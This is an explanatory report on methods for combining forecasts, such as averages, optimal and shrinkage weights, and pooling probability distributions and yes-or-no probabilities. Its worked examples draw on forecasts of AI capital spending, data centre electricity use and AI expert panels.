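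Analysts may have tended to underestimate spending even before the boom. Barron's found that they had raised their first estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% across five companies, but that the average revision over the past decade was also upward, at 33%. This record probably overstates the bias, because Barron's chose today's biggest spenders, which are more likely than other companies to have spent more than analysts expected.

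Three years of errors from a single boom are also weak evidence. If errors in different years have a correlation of 0.6, three years are worth about 1.4 independent ones under the formula for averaging forecasts. None of the three was a downturn like 2023, when Vanguard's total fell by 3%.

Correcting the consensus forecast for the full size of its previous error gives an implausible result. In September 2026, the consensus for 2027 spending was $1.1 trillion. About a year earlier, the consensus for 2026 was $465 billion, and spending is now on course to be 1.7 times that. Applying the same ratio to 2027 gives nearly $1.9 trillion, about a third more than the $1.4 trillion that Goldman thought the companies could finance.

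Applying half the correction is easier to defend. Outcomes have averaged about 1.4 times the January consensus, so an analyst could add 20% to the consensus in January 2027. If the consensus is still $1.1 trillion then, the corrected forecast would be about $1.3 trillion, close to TrendForce's forecast restated for the five American companies. The choice of half is a judgement, so the published consensus should appear beside the corrected figure. The same rule would have left the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 about 20% too low, instead of 30% and 32%. If spending growth slows in 2027 and the consensus turns out to be right, the corrected forecast will be 20% too high.

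A percentage correction to electricity forecasts would be a mistake, because the direction of the error has changed more than once. Utilities' record of overestimating demand also comes from a period when US generation rose slowly, so it is a poor guide to how large their errors will be during an AI boom. It is better to fix specific faults, such as utilities counting the same proposed data centre more than once. Koomey and colleagues report that utilities have begun to tighten their criteria and assign probabilities to projects at different stages.

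The recent errors in adoption forecasts are too small to correct. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to predict their own use of AI, but they want a longer run of data before calling it a trend.

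## Which average works best, and should some forecasts count more?

Forecasts should be averaged only if they cover the same quantity. The mean of Gartner's September 2025 forecast of that year's AI spending ($1,479 billion) and IDC's total ($318 billion) is about $898 billion, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is $686 billion. Neither average measures AI spending as either firm defines it. If a third firm used Gartner's definition and published the same total, the mean would rise to about $1,092 billion, so the result depends on how many firms use each definition.

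The choice between the mean and the geometric mean matters little here once the figures are harmonised. Gartner's July 2026 forecast implies that buyers spent about $289 billion on AI servers in 2025, and IDC's total without storage is about $310 billion. The mean and the geometric mean of those two figures are both about $300 billion, whereas before harmonisation the two averages differed by $212 billion.

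### The error of a mean

Let x be one forecaster's number, m the mean of all the forecasts and y the outcome. Each forecaster's error is the distance from the forecast to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the outcome:

x − y = (x − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the forecasters gives

average of (x − y)² = average of (x − m)² + 2(m − y) × average of (x − m) + (m − y)².

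The middle term is zero, because the forecasts' distances from their own mean cancel out. Rearranging gives

(m − y)² = average of (x − y)² − average of (x − m)².

The squared error of the mean forecast therefore equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the spread (the variance of the forecasts around their mean). The table applies this to three invented sets of forecasts, each with an outcome of 420.

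| Forecasts | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean | The mean misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 305, 310 | 13,242 | 17 | 13,225 | 115 |
| 250, 400, 500 | 11,900 | 10,556 | 1,344 | 37 |
| 250, 400, 500, 1,000 | 93,025 | 79,219 | 13,806 | 118 |

The mean's squared error equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so it is never larger than that average. Someone who doesn't know which forecaster is best can expect the mean to do at least as well as a forecaster picked at random.

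The mean can still be less accurate than the best forecaster. In the second row, the forecast of 400 misses by only 20. A wider spread also doesn't make the mean more accurate by itself. Adding a forecast of 1,000 multiplies the spread by more than seven, but it raises the average squared error by a larger amount, so the mean's error triples.

The identity also implies that averaging helps little when forecasters share an error. The four recent forecasts of 2027 capital spending range from $1.1 trillion to $1.28 trillion, with a standard deviation of $66 billion. If their typical error is 29%, or about $349 billion, the error of their average will be only $6 billion smaller.

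### Mean, median, trimmed mean and geometric mean

The median is the middle forecast, or the mean of the middle two. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The geometric mean of n forecasts is the nth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back.

Five forecasts of the world's data centre electricity use in 2030 show how differently these averages behave. Four are recent: 556 TWh (the Boston Consulting Group's 127 GW at a load factor of 50%), 950 TWh (the IEA), 980 TWh (Gartner) and 1,160 TWh (the IEA's early 2025 forecast, using LBNL's figure for the United States). The fifth, which Andrae and Edler made in 2015, is 2,967 TWh.

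| Average | Four recent forecasts | With the 2015 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 912 TWh | 1,323 TWh | +45% |
| Geometric mean | 880 TWh | 1,122 TWh | +28% |
| Trimmed mean | 965 TWh | 1,030 TWh | +7% |
| Median | 965 TWh | 980 TWh | +2% |

An analyst should drop the 2015 forecast anyway, since its assumptions about efficiency have already failed. Some bad forecasts are harder to recognise, and the median limits the effect of any that the analyst keeps by mistake. But the median doesn't reflect how far away the other forecasts are. If Gartner and the IEA both moved to 1,100 TWh, the median of the four recent forecasts would also be 1,100 TWh, whatever the Boston Consulting Group predicted.

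Past tests don't settle which average is best. *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman, Li and Kang, lists one study that found no significant difference between the mean and the median, one that favoured the mean and two that favoured the median. In one of those two, Francis Galton's 1907 study, the median of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was within nine pounds of the truth. The review also cites evidence that trimmed means do well when forecasts vary a lot, as most long-range AI forecasts do.

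A stronger argument for the geometric mean or the median applies when a quantity grows by multiplication. In an invented example, two forecasters start from 100, and one expects growth of 20% a year while the other expects 80%. After one year, the mean of their forecasts is 150, which implies growth of 50%. After five years, they forecast 249 and 1,890. The mean is 1,069, which implies growth of 61% a year, although neither forecaster's expected growth rate has changed. The further ahead they forecast, the closer the mean's growth rate gets to 80%. The geometric mean after five years is 686, and it implies growth of 47% a year at every horizon.

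Errors in such quantities also tend to be multiplicative. If the outcome is 1,000, a forecast that is too high by a factor of two is 2,000, and one that is too low by the same factor is 500. The mean of the two forecasts is 1,250, and their geometric mean is 1,000. The identity for squared errors also holds if we replace the original numbers with their logarithms and the mean with the geometric mean.

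The geometric mean has drawbacks. A single forecast of zero makes it zero. It is a good estimate of a median, but a lender or an insurer may need the expected value, which is higher when a boom is possible. The geometric mean is also never higher than the ordinary mean, so it does worse when all the forecasts are too low, as has usually happened with capital spending. But for the four 2027 forecasts, the two averages differ by only $2 billion.

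### The best weights for two forecasts

If one forecaster is usually more accurate, it seems that their forecasts should count more. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how much more. Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them with the first general analysis of the problem.

Suppose the errors of two forecasts average zero in the long run, have variances σ₁² and σ₂², and have correlation r. An analyst gives the first forecast a weight of w and the second 1 − w. The combined error has variance

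w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂.

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)rσ₁σ₂ = 0.

Solving for w gives

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

In this invented example, the first forecaster's typical error is 10% and the second's is 20%.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
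|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| 0.8 | 133% | 8.9% | 14.3% |

When two forecasters' errors are independent, a forecaster whose errors are typically twice as large as the other's should still get a fifth of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker forecast should get no weight, and above that its weight should be negative. The weaker forecaster then tends to make the same mistakes as the better one, only larger, so the gap between their forecasts is evidence about the better one's error. If the better forecaster says 300 and the weaker one says 330, the best estimate at a correlation of 0.8 is 290.

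Few analysts would publish a number lower than both of the forecasts behind it, and they would be right to hesitate, because the best weights are very sensitive to the inputs when forecasts are highly correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.9. If both forecasts have a typical error of 10%, each gets half the weight. If the second forecast's typical error is 11%, the first gets 96%. If the analyst has mixed up which forecast has the larger error, the first should get only 4%. With errors of 10% and 11%, the best weights lower the error variance by only about 5% compared with equal weights.

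The formula extends to any number of forecasts, but the analyst needs the variance of each forecast's error and the correlation between each pair of errors, which makes 36 numbers for eight forecasts. The formula also doesn't correct a bias that the forecasters share, because it assumes there isn't one.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An analyst has to estimate the weights from past errors, and estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) combined economic growth forecasts based on up to 73 predictors per country. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, were those that responded least to each forecast's recent accuracy. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle because weights that use more information should do better.

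Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle, that a simple average often beats one with estimated weights, to errors in estimating the weights. These errors make estimated weights wrong on any particular occasion, even though they are right on average. Equal weights may be slightly wrong, but they avoid estimation error.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, calculated how much estimating the weights increases the variance of a combination of two forecasts. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the increase equals the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. To measure the effect, they simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used the latest value and the other used the value before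 it, with weights estimated from 30 past observations. They repeated this a million times for each setting.

Bates and Granger's formula gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did when the two forecasts were about equally accurate, but about 16% lower when their accuracy differed most. A simpler rule that ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance raised the variance by about 1% at worst and lowered it by up to 14%. The simpler rule therefore kept nearly all of the benefit with much less risk, which is consistent with Smith and Wallis's advice to leave correlations out.

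*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) reports that using a regression to estimate the weights of m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the expected squared error by (m − 1) ÷ T in the best case. In the example with typical errors of 10% and 11%, the possible gain is about 5%, so the analyst needs about 21 past outcomes to break even. With three outcomes, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by about 33%.

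Elliott and Liao also tested real forecasters, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists for GDP forecasts since 1968. They took every trio of forecasters who had all made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods, 6,648 trios in all. The plain average beat the estimated weights in about half of the trios on data not used to set the weights. In simulations based on how alike these forecasters were, the best possible weights mostly improved on the average by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past outcomes, nearly all of the gains were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights.

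The problem of estimating weights gets worse with many forecasts. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Lee and Lee (2025) combined 119 forecasts of five US economic series, such as inflation and unemployment, using 480 months of data to set the weights. Ordinary regression produced squared errors 1.14 to 2.06 times those of the plain average.

Some evidence favours unequal weights. When Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested ways to combine the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, few methods beat the plain average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, a November 2026 paper on predicting intensive-care patients' measurements, reports a clearer success for fitted weights. They cut errors by 8.67% compared with the best single model, while the best fixed rule cut them by 7.89%. That advantage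 is less than one percentage point, even though hospital records supply far more observations for each weight than economic statistics do.

The differences are often too small to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), a different paper with the same title as Lee and Lee's, shows that the usual tests of forecast accuracy can hardly distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. If estimated weights fail to beat the equal average, or beat it only narrowly, that is therefore weak evidence about whether they are useful.

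Old weights can also mislead when the world changes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work showing that weights fitted to past data may do worse than a plain average when every model is wrong in some way and the underlying relationships shift. Weights for capital spending forecasts based on the years to 2023, when spending fell, would have favored forecasters who were good at predicting a slowdown.

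### Forecasters who repeat one another

Equal weights also have a weakness, because they count a forecast twice if two publishers repeat it. In an invented example, three forecasters are equally accurate in the long run, and two of them always agree. They say 100, 100 and 130. Equal weights give an average of 110, while giving half the weight to the third forecaster gives 115.

The identity for squared errors explains why 115 is better. It also holds for weighted averages if every term uses the same weights. If all forecasters are equally accurate, the average squared error is the same for any weights, so the best weights maximize the expected spread. Here the spread is 200 with equal weights and 225 when the third forecaster gets half the weight. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves the same result for a family of accuracy measures, and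 suggests that equal accuracy is a plausible default assumption when there is little evidence about who is better.

Elliott and Liao found that the plain average does worst when some forecasts are near-copies of each other. In one of their simulations, six of eight forecasters say almost the same thing and the other two make independent errors. The squared error is 1.74 for the plain average, 1.61 for a weighted average with estimated weights, and 1.53 for an average of the subset with the best past record. The lowest achievable error is 1.50. When Elliott and Liao drew the correlations at random instead, the plain average beat both alternatives.

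An analyst can find many of the copied AI forecasts, such as papers that repeat an IEA projection, by reading the sources, without needing the forecasters' track records. Forecasts that share only some of their data are harder to handle. A reasonable approach is to group forecasts by their main source, average within each group, and then average the groups. Because the analyst has to judge how to draw the groups, it is worth checking whether another grouping changes the answer much.

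Averaging also gives too much weight to what every forecaster already knows, even if nobody copies anyone. Wallis uses a model in which each forecaster has one piece of public information and one private piece. Suppose eight forecasters each give equal weight to the two pieces, and each piece alone has a typical error of 100. Each forecast then has a typical error of 71. The mean of the eight forecasts has a typical error of 53, because the private errors partly cancel but the public error appears in every forecast. Combining the same information in the best way would reduce the typical error to 33.

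An analyst who knows the public forecast can find the best estimate by moving the mean away from it. If the public forecast is 1,000 and the eight forecasters average 1,100, the best estimate in this example is 1,178. Wallis describes a test by Crowe, who used past revisions to correct the average forecast of economic growth in 38 countries. The correction improved accuracy by about 5% in 2007 and 2008.

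Company guidance is the public information in forecasts of capital spending. Moving the consensus further from the guidance helps only if the analysts' other information is independent. Many of them talk to the same chip makers and server suppliers, and if those suppliers are too optimistic, the adjustment makes the error larger.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts who have no public track record. The analyst first asks each expert test questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert doesn't. The expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each test question, then answers the real questions in the same way.

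An expert's weight is proportional to the product of a calibration score and an information score. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values lie below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from these percentages at least as much as this expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold get no weight.

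Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each give ranges for ten test questions. One true value falls below Ana's range, four fall in the lower half, four in the upper half and one above it. For Ben, none fall below, three fall in each half and four fall above. Ana's calibration score is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.008. Even if Ben's narrower ranges give him twice Ana's information score, she gets 98% of the weight.

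The example of Ana and Ben shows how severe the scoring is. The method also needs care in a boom, because the calibration score treats the questions as independent. If Ben's four misses all concern spending on chips, servers, data centres and power in the same quarter, one mistake may have caused them all. The analyst should therefore choose test questions that cover different subjects and dates.

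Some AI questions would be suitable for testing forecasters' skill. By spring 2027, published results should show how much Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent in the fourth quarter of 2026, what IDC's tracker recorded for servers and storage, and what share of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI in December. But research firms rarely publish percentiles, so the analyst would have to ask the forecasters for them. Skill at predicting next quarter may also be a poor guide to skill at predicting 2030, because the 2030 outcome depends more on whether the boom lasts than on suppliers' current orders.

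### Part of the way from equal weights

Equal weights ignore track records, and estimated weights trust them too much. Shrinkage is a compromise between the two. For n forecasts, the analyst uses

weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) × 1/n,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the estimated weights for two forecasts are 80% and 20%, a λ of 0.25 gives 57.5% and 42.5%.

The value of λ should depend on how much evidence there is. *Forecast combinations* describes a Bayesian method, proposed by Clemen and Winkler in 1986, that treats the analyst's prior belief as a number of extra observations. Their formula applies this to the variances and correlations of the errors, but the same idea gives a rough rule for weights. If equal weights count as 12 observations and there are 3 real ones, λ is 3 ÷ (12 + 3), or 0.2.

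With enough data, the analyst can test different values of λ instead. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (July 2026) does this with monthly forecasts, estimating weights on the earliest months, choosing λ on a later block, and evaluating the result on the months after that. One version uses 126 months just to choose λ.

Shrinkage also did much better than an ordinary regression in Lee and Lee's tests. One method started from equal weights and moved away from them in small steps, as long as the data supported it. Its squared errors were between 0.93 and 1.01 times those of the plain average, so it was up to 7% better and almost never worse. But it used 480 months of data, and nobody has a record that long for AI.

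### Short records and moving definitions

Capital spending has the best records of any AI quantity, so it is the fairest test of weighting. Analysts now expect $799 billion for 2026. Goldman Sachs' December 2025 figure was $72 billion lower, and that month's consensus of $527 billion was $272 billion lower. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared gap from $799 billion gives Goldman 93% of the weight.

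The table applies three sets of weights to the September 2026 forecasts for 2027, which were $1,230 billion from Goldman and $1,100 billion from the consensus. The middle row counts equal weights as nine observations and the 2026 result as one.

| Method | Weight on Goldman | Combined forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | $1,165 billion |
| Shrinkage, λ = 0.1 | 54% | $1,171 billion |
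| Weights from 2026 errors | 93% | $1,221 billion |

The weights from 2026 errors rest on one outcome, and the comparison is unfair because Goldman's $727 billion was the most it thought possible, while the consensus was a point forecast. The middle row's forecast is easier to defend, but it differs from the equal-weight forecast by only $6 billion. The choice of method changes the forecast by at most $56 billion. If the outcome is again about 1.5 times the consensus, it will be around $1,650 billion, which no weights between 0% and 100% can produce. Correcting for the forecasts' shared bias matters much more than choosing their weights.

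Past errors are harder to use for weighting market forecasts. Using them would penalize Gartner for widening its scope, which probably explains most of the 18% gap between its September 2025 forecast of that year's AI spending and its latest figure. It would also reward IDC for being late, because IDC's 5% error for 2025 comes from a forecast still in circulation after the year had ended. Scoring forecasters fairly requires forecasts of the same quantity, made equally far in advance, and an outcome measured by the original definition.

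Forecasts for single companies and quarters would build up a record faster. Five large cloud companies report four times a year, which gives 20 outcomes a year, but a boom raises all of them together. If the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.6, those 20 outcomes carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a rule that gives equal weights the same influence as nine observations would set λ at about 0.15.

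## How should ranges, scenarios and probabilities be combined?

Published ranges rarely come with a probability that the outcome will fall inside them, so an analyst can't combine them directly with other forecasts. LBNL's range for US data centre electricity use in 2030, 521 to 843 TWh, comes from a stress test in which Smith and colleagues moved every uncertain assumption in the same direction. BloombergNEF's chip scenario, in which US data centres add 207 GW by 2033, leaves out shortages that could slow construction, so it is closer to an upper bound than to an expected value.

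Treating LBNL's range as a 90% interval of a normal distribution gives a standard deviation of 98 TWh, while treating it as a 50% interval gives 239 TWh.

LBNL's separate runs allow a rough estimate of how likely the bottom of the range is. Fewer chips lower electricity use by 71 TWh, and shorter server lives lower it by 59 TWh. This estimate assumes, for illustration, that each factor has a 10% chance of lowering use by at least that much, and that the two effects are independent and normally distributed. Independent deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so there is a 10% chance that together they lower use by at least √(71² + 59²) = 92 TWh. The chance of a result below 521 TWh, the bottom of the range, is then about 4%. The true chance is probably higher, because the model excludes technological breakthroughs and changes in markets, regulation and power supply.

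### Ranges without probabilities

The best remedy is to ask the forecaster for probabilities. For example, one could ask which value the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below and which value it has a 10% chance of exceeding.

If the forecaster doesn't answer, the analyst can assign probabilities and publish them. BloombergNEF's base case has US data centres adding about 144 GW by 2033, 63 GW less than its chip scenario. Averaging the two gives 176 GW, which amounts to assigning a 50% chance to the chip scenario, in which nothing holds construction back. An analyst who thinks that chance is 20% should report 157 GW. The 20% is a judgement, but readers can see it and replace it with their own.

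Using the midpoint of a range as the central estimate is also an unstated judgement. LBNL's 2024 report gave 325 to 580 TWh for 2028 with no central value, so readers who needed one had to choose it. The midpoint, about 453 TWh, is close to the 464 TWh that Smith and colleagues now forecast for that year. But the midpoint of Smith and colleagues' range for 2030 is 682 TWh, which is 33 TWh above their reference case.

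An analyst with no basis for assigning probabilities can report an envelope, the range from the lowest figure in any forecast to the highest. An envelope helps a planner who wants to know whether a design would cope with every published case. But adding a forecast can widen the envelope but never narrow it, and one bad study can determine its width. Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed projections of worldwide data centre electricity use in 2030 that ranged from 210 to 7,900 TWh.

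### Two ways to average distributions

When forecasters give full probability distributions, an analyst can average either the probabilities or the values. The linear pool takes each possible value and averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to an outcome at or below it. Quantile averaging takes each probability and averages the forecasters' values, so the combined 90th percentile is the mean of their 90th percentiles. For n forecasters,

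linear pool: F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] ÷ n,

quantile averaging: Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] ÷ n,

where F(x) is the probability of an outcome at or below x, and Q(p) is the value that the outcome has probability p of not exceeding.

In this invented example, Lena and Hugo forecast electricity use in TWh. Both give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 50, but Lena's mean is 600 and Hugo's is 900.

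| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 750 | 750 |
| Standard deviation | 158 | 50 |
| 10th percentile | 558 | 686 |
| 90th percentile | 942 | 814 |
| Chance of 700 to 800 | 2% | 68% |
| Chance of more than 850 | 42% | 2% |

The variance of the linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means, which is 50² + 150² = 25,000, so its standard deviation is about 158. For quantile averaging, Lena's value at any probability is 600 + 50z and Hugo's is 900 + 50z, where z is the standard normal quantile at that probability. Their average is 750 + 50z, a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as each original forecast, 50.

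The linear pool has two peaks, near 600 and 900 TWh, and very little probability around its mean. Quantile averaging produces a single peak at 750 TWh, an outcome that both forecasters consider very unlikely. A grid planner who needs the chance of demand above 850 TWh would get 42% from the linear pool and 2% from quantile averaging.

Whether the linear pool or quantile averaging is the better choice depends on why Lena and Hugo disagree. Suppose Lena assumes that power shortages will hold back construction, and Hugo assumes that operators will build their own gas plants. One of them is probably roughly right, so the linear pool describes the situation better. If they instead use the same model but estimate its inputs from different small samples of servers, their disagreement is noise. The truth is then more likely to lie between their forecasts, which favours quantile averaging.

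However, noise can't plausibly explain a gap this large if their stated uncertainty is accurate. The difference between two independent forecasts with standard deviations of 50 has a standard deviation of 71, so a gap of 300 is more than four standard deviations. Either Lena and Hugo hold different assumptions or they are both overconfident, and in both cases a combined standard deviation of 50 is too small. If their means were 730 and 770, the linear pool's standard deviation would be 54 and the choice would hardly matter.

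Forecasters sometimes use both methods. *Flusion* (2024), which describes an influenza forecasting system, averages the quantiles of three models. For the first forecast of the season, it also used a linear pool to combine versions of the models run with and without the latest reported value. That is a sensible way to handle a doubtful data point, because the point is either reliable or not. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) covers a case in which the differences between forecasts are closer to pure noise, because they come from training the same neural network several times. It averages the quantiles, then shifts and rescales the combined distribution by amounts set from past data.

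### Which method has been more accurate?

Tests on economists' forecasts favour quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and never a larger variance. In their tests on probability forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was too wide or too narrow. *Forecast combinations* reports that a 2017 study by Busetti also favoured quantile averaging when the individual forecasts had large biases.

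*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* extends the result about variance to other measures of spread. The linear pool is at least as spread out as the quantile average under a condition that squared error always meets. The paper also constructs exceptions for other measures, but they are unusual in practice.

Evidence from expert judgement counts against quantile averaging. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, applied the method to 49 studies in which experts had given ranges for quantities with known values. In 28 of them (57%), a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the combined ranges were accurate. If they had all been accurate, the test would have rejected about two or three. Cooke is not a neutral judge, because he developed a rival method that weights experts by their performance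 on test questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rejection rate.

The two findings are compatible if the economists in the survey are less overconfident than the experts in Cooke's studies. Quantile averaging keeps the forecasters' own level of confidence, so it works badly when their ranges are too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) makes the same point and proposes a method that lies between the linear pool and quantile averaging and has the same mean as both.

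AI spending forecasters seem overconfident, since the typical error of past capital spending forecasts was nearly five times the spread of the current ones. Few publish distributions, but a distribution that reflected only the current spread would be far too narrow. The linear pool is the safer default for long-range AI forecasts, though its distribution will still be too narrow if all the forecasters share an error.

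### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large practical test of quantile methods. From March 2020, dozens of academic teams sent weekly forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub (*Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks*, 2023). Each team gave a median and a set of intervals, and the Hub combined the teams' values at each probability level.

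*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) compared the mean and the median of the teams' quantiles, each with and without weights. The unweighted median was a good choice because the teams' relative accuracy kept changing and some forecasts were occasionally far out of line with the reported data. In February 2021, for example, two teams' distributions for deaths in Ohio one week ahead were extremely wide. Such forecasts affect the mean much more than the median. Weights based on past accuracy helped when some teams were consistently accurate.

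The Hub's combined forecasts were precise one week ahead and became less accurate as the horizon lengthened to four weeks. The Hub forecasts deaths and can check its method every week, but forecasters of data centre capacity in 2030 will wait four years for a single outcome. They can still copy the Hub's format by agreeing on one target quantity and publishing the same quantiles for it.

### Yes-or-no questions

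For an event that either happens or doesn't, the linear pool is the mean probability. If three forecasters say 10%, 30% and 60%, the mean is 33%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, here 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.415, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.415 ÷ 1.415 = 29%.

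The choice of averaging method matters most for rare events. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts give 1% and 10% to the same event. The mean of their probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. The essay argues for the mean when nobody knows which expert to trust, because a 50% chance that the answer is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 10% give an overall chance of 5.5%. An insurer who would pay out $100 million if the event happened would expect to lose $5.5 million, so a premium based on 3.2% would be too low.

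The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. When new evidence multiplies every forecaster's odds by the same factor, it gives the same result whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after the update. Suppose all three forecasters learn something that doubles the odds of the event. Their probabilities rise from 10%, 30% and 60% to 18%, 46% and 75%, which average 46%. If the analyst instead averages the original probabilities to get 33% and then doubles the odds, the result is 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives 45% in either order.

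The main weakness of the geometric mean of odds is its sensitivity to anyone who is nearly certain. If one expert says 10% and the other says one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 0.03%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5%. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, uses this method for its estimates of extreme risks. For accidental biological or chemical events, its members gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the group published 2.6%, compared with an ordinary mean of 4.3%.

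When no probability is close to 0% or 100%, the methods give about the same result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both methods give a combined probability of 56%.

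### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Some analysts move the combined probability further from 50%, which is known as extremising. They usually do this by raising the combined odds to a power a greater than 1. With a = 1.5, a combined probability of 29% (odds of 0.415) becomes 21% (odds of 0.267).

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two arguments for moving a combined probability further from 50%. The first is that the probability scale ends at 0% and 100%, so a forecaster whose best estimate would be 95% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only five points. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%. This argument doesn't apply to the median, and arguably not to the geometric mean of odds. The second argument applies to all three methods. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is therefore cautious, but the group as a whole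 knows more and should be more confident.

Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, so together they multiply the odds by 12.7, and the combined forecast should be 93%. The geometric mean of the three forecasters' odds gives only 70%, but raising it to the power a = 3 gives 93%. If all three read the same report, however, 70% is right and any a above 1 makes the forecast worse. The best value of a is therefore between 1 and the number of forecasters, and it should be closer to 1 the more evidence they share.

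Extremising can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. If the three forecasters start from a base rate of 10%, and independent evidence moves each of them to 20%, the correct combination is 56%, but extremising with a = 3 gives 1.5%. The method assumes that everyone started at 50%, so it treats 20% as evidence against the event.

### What remains when everyone answers the same question

Panels of experts show how much forecasters disagree when they share the same definitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. They all see the same question, background data and rules for deciding the outcome. On most questions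 about quantities, they give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile.

Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's three percentiles, combined the distributions in a linear pool and split the pool's variance as in the example of Lena and Hugo. Across all such questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. In that example, disagreement accounts for 90%.

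Forecasts of one precisely defined quantity can still differ more than threefold. Asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more.

The table also uses these answers to compare the pooling methods on real AI forecasts, showing the middle half of the combined distribution for each. The right-hand column is based on the median of the experts' values at each percentile, the method the Hub used.

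| Question | Linear pool | Median of the experts' percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 7.3% to 34.6% | 9% to 28% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI helped to discover, 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 10% to 43% |

The linear pool's ranges are about 1.4 times as wide. Murphy and colleagues warn that the linear pool may not be the most accurate combination, because pooling well-calibrated forecasts linearly produces a miscalibrated one. They also caution that the ends of each distribution depend on the curve they fitted.

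Some of the disagreement is noise in individual answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares two ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, given nine months apart by the same 264 experts and superforecasters. On a scale with levels from 5 to 10, the experts' average rose by only 0.20, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of the same people may help separate such noise from genuine changes of mind.

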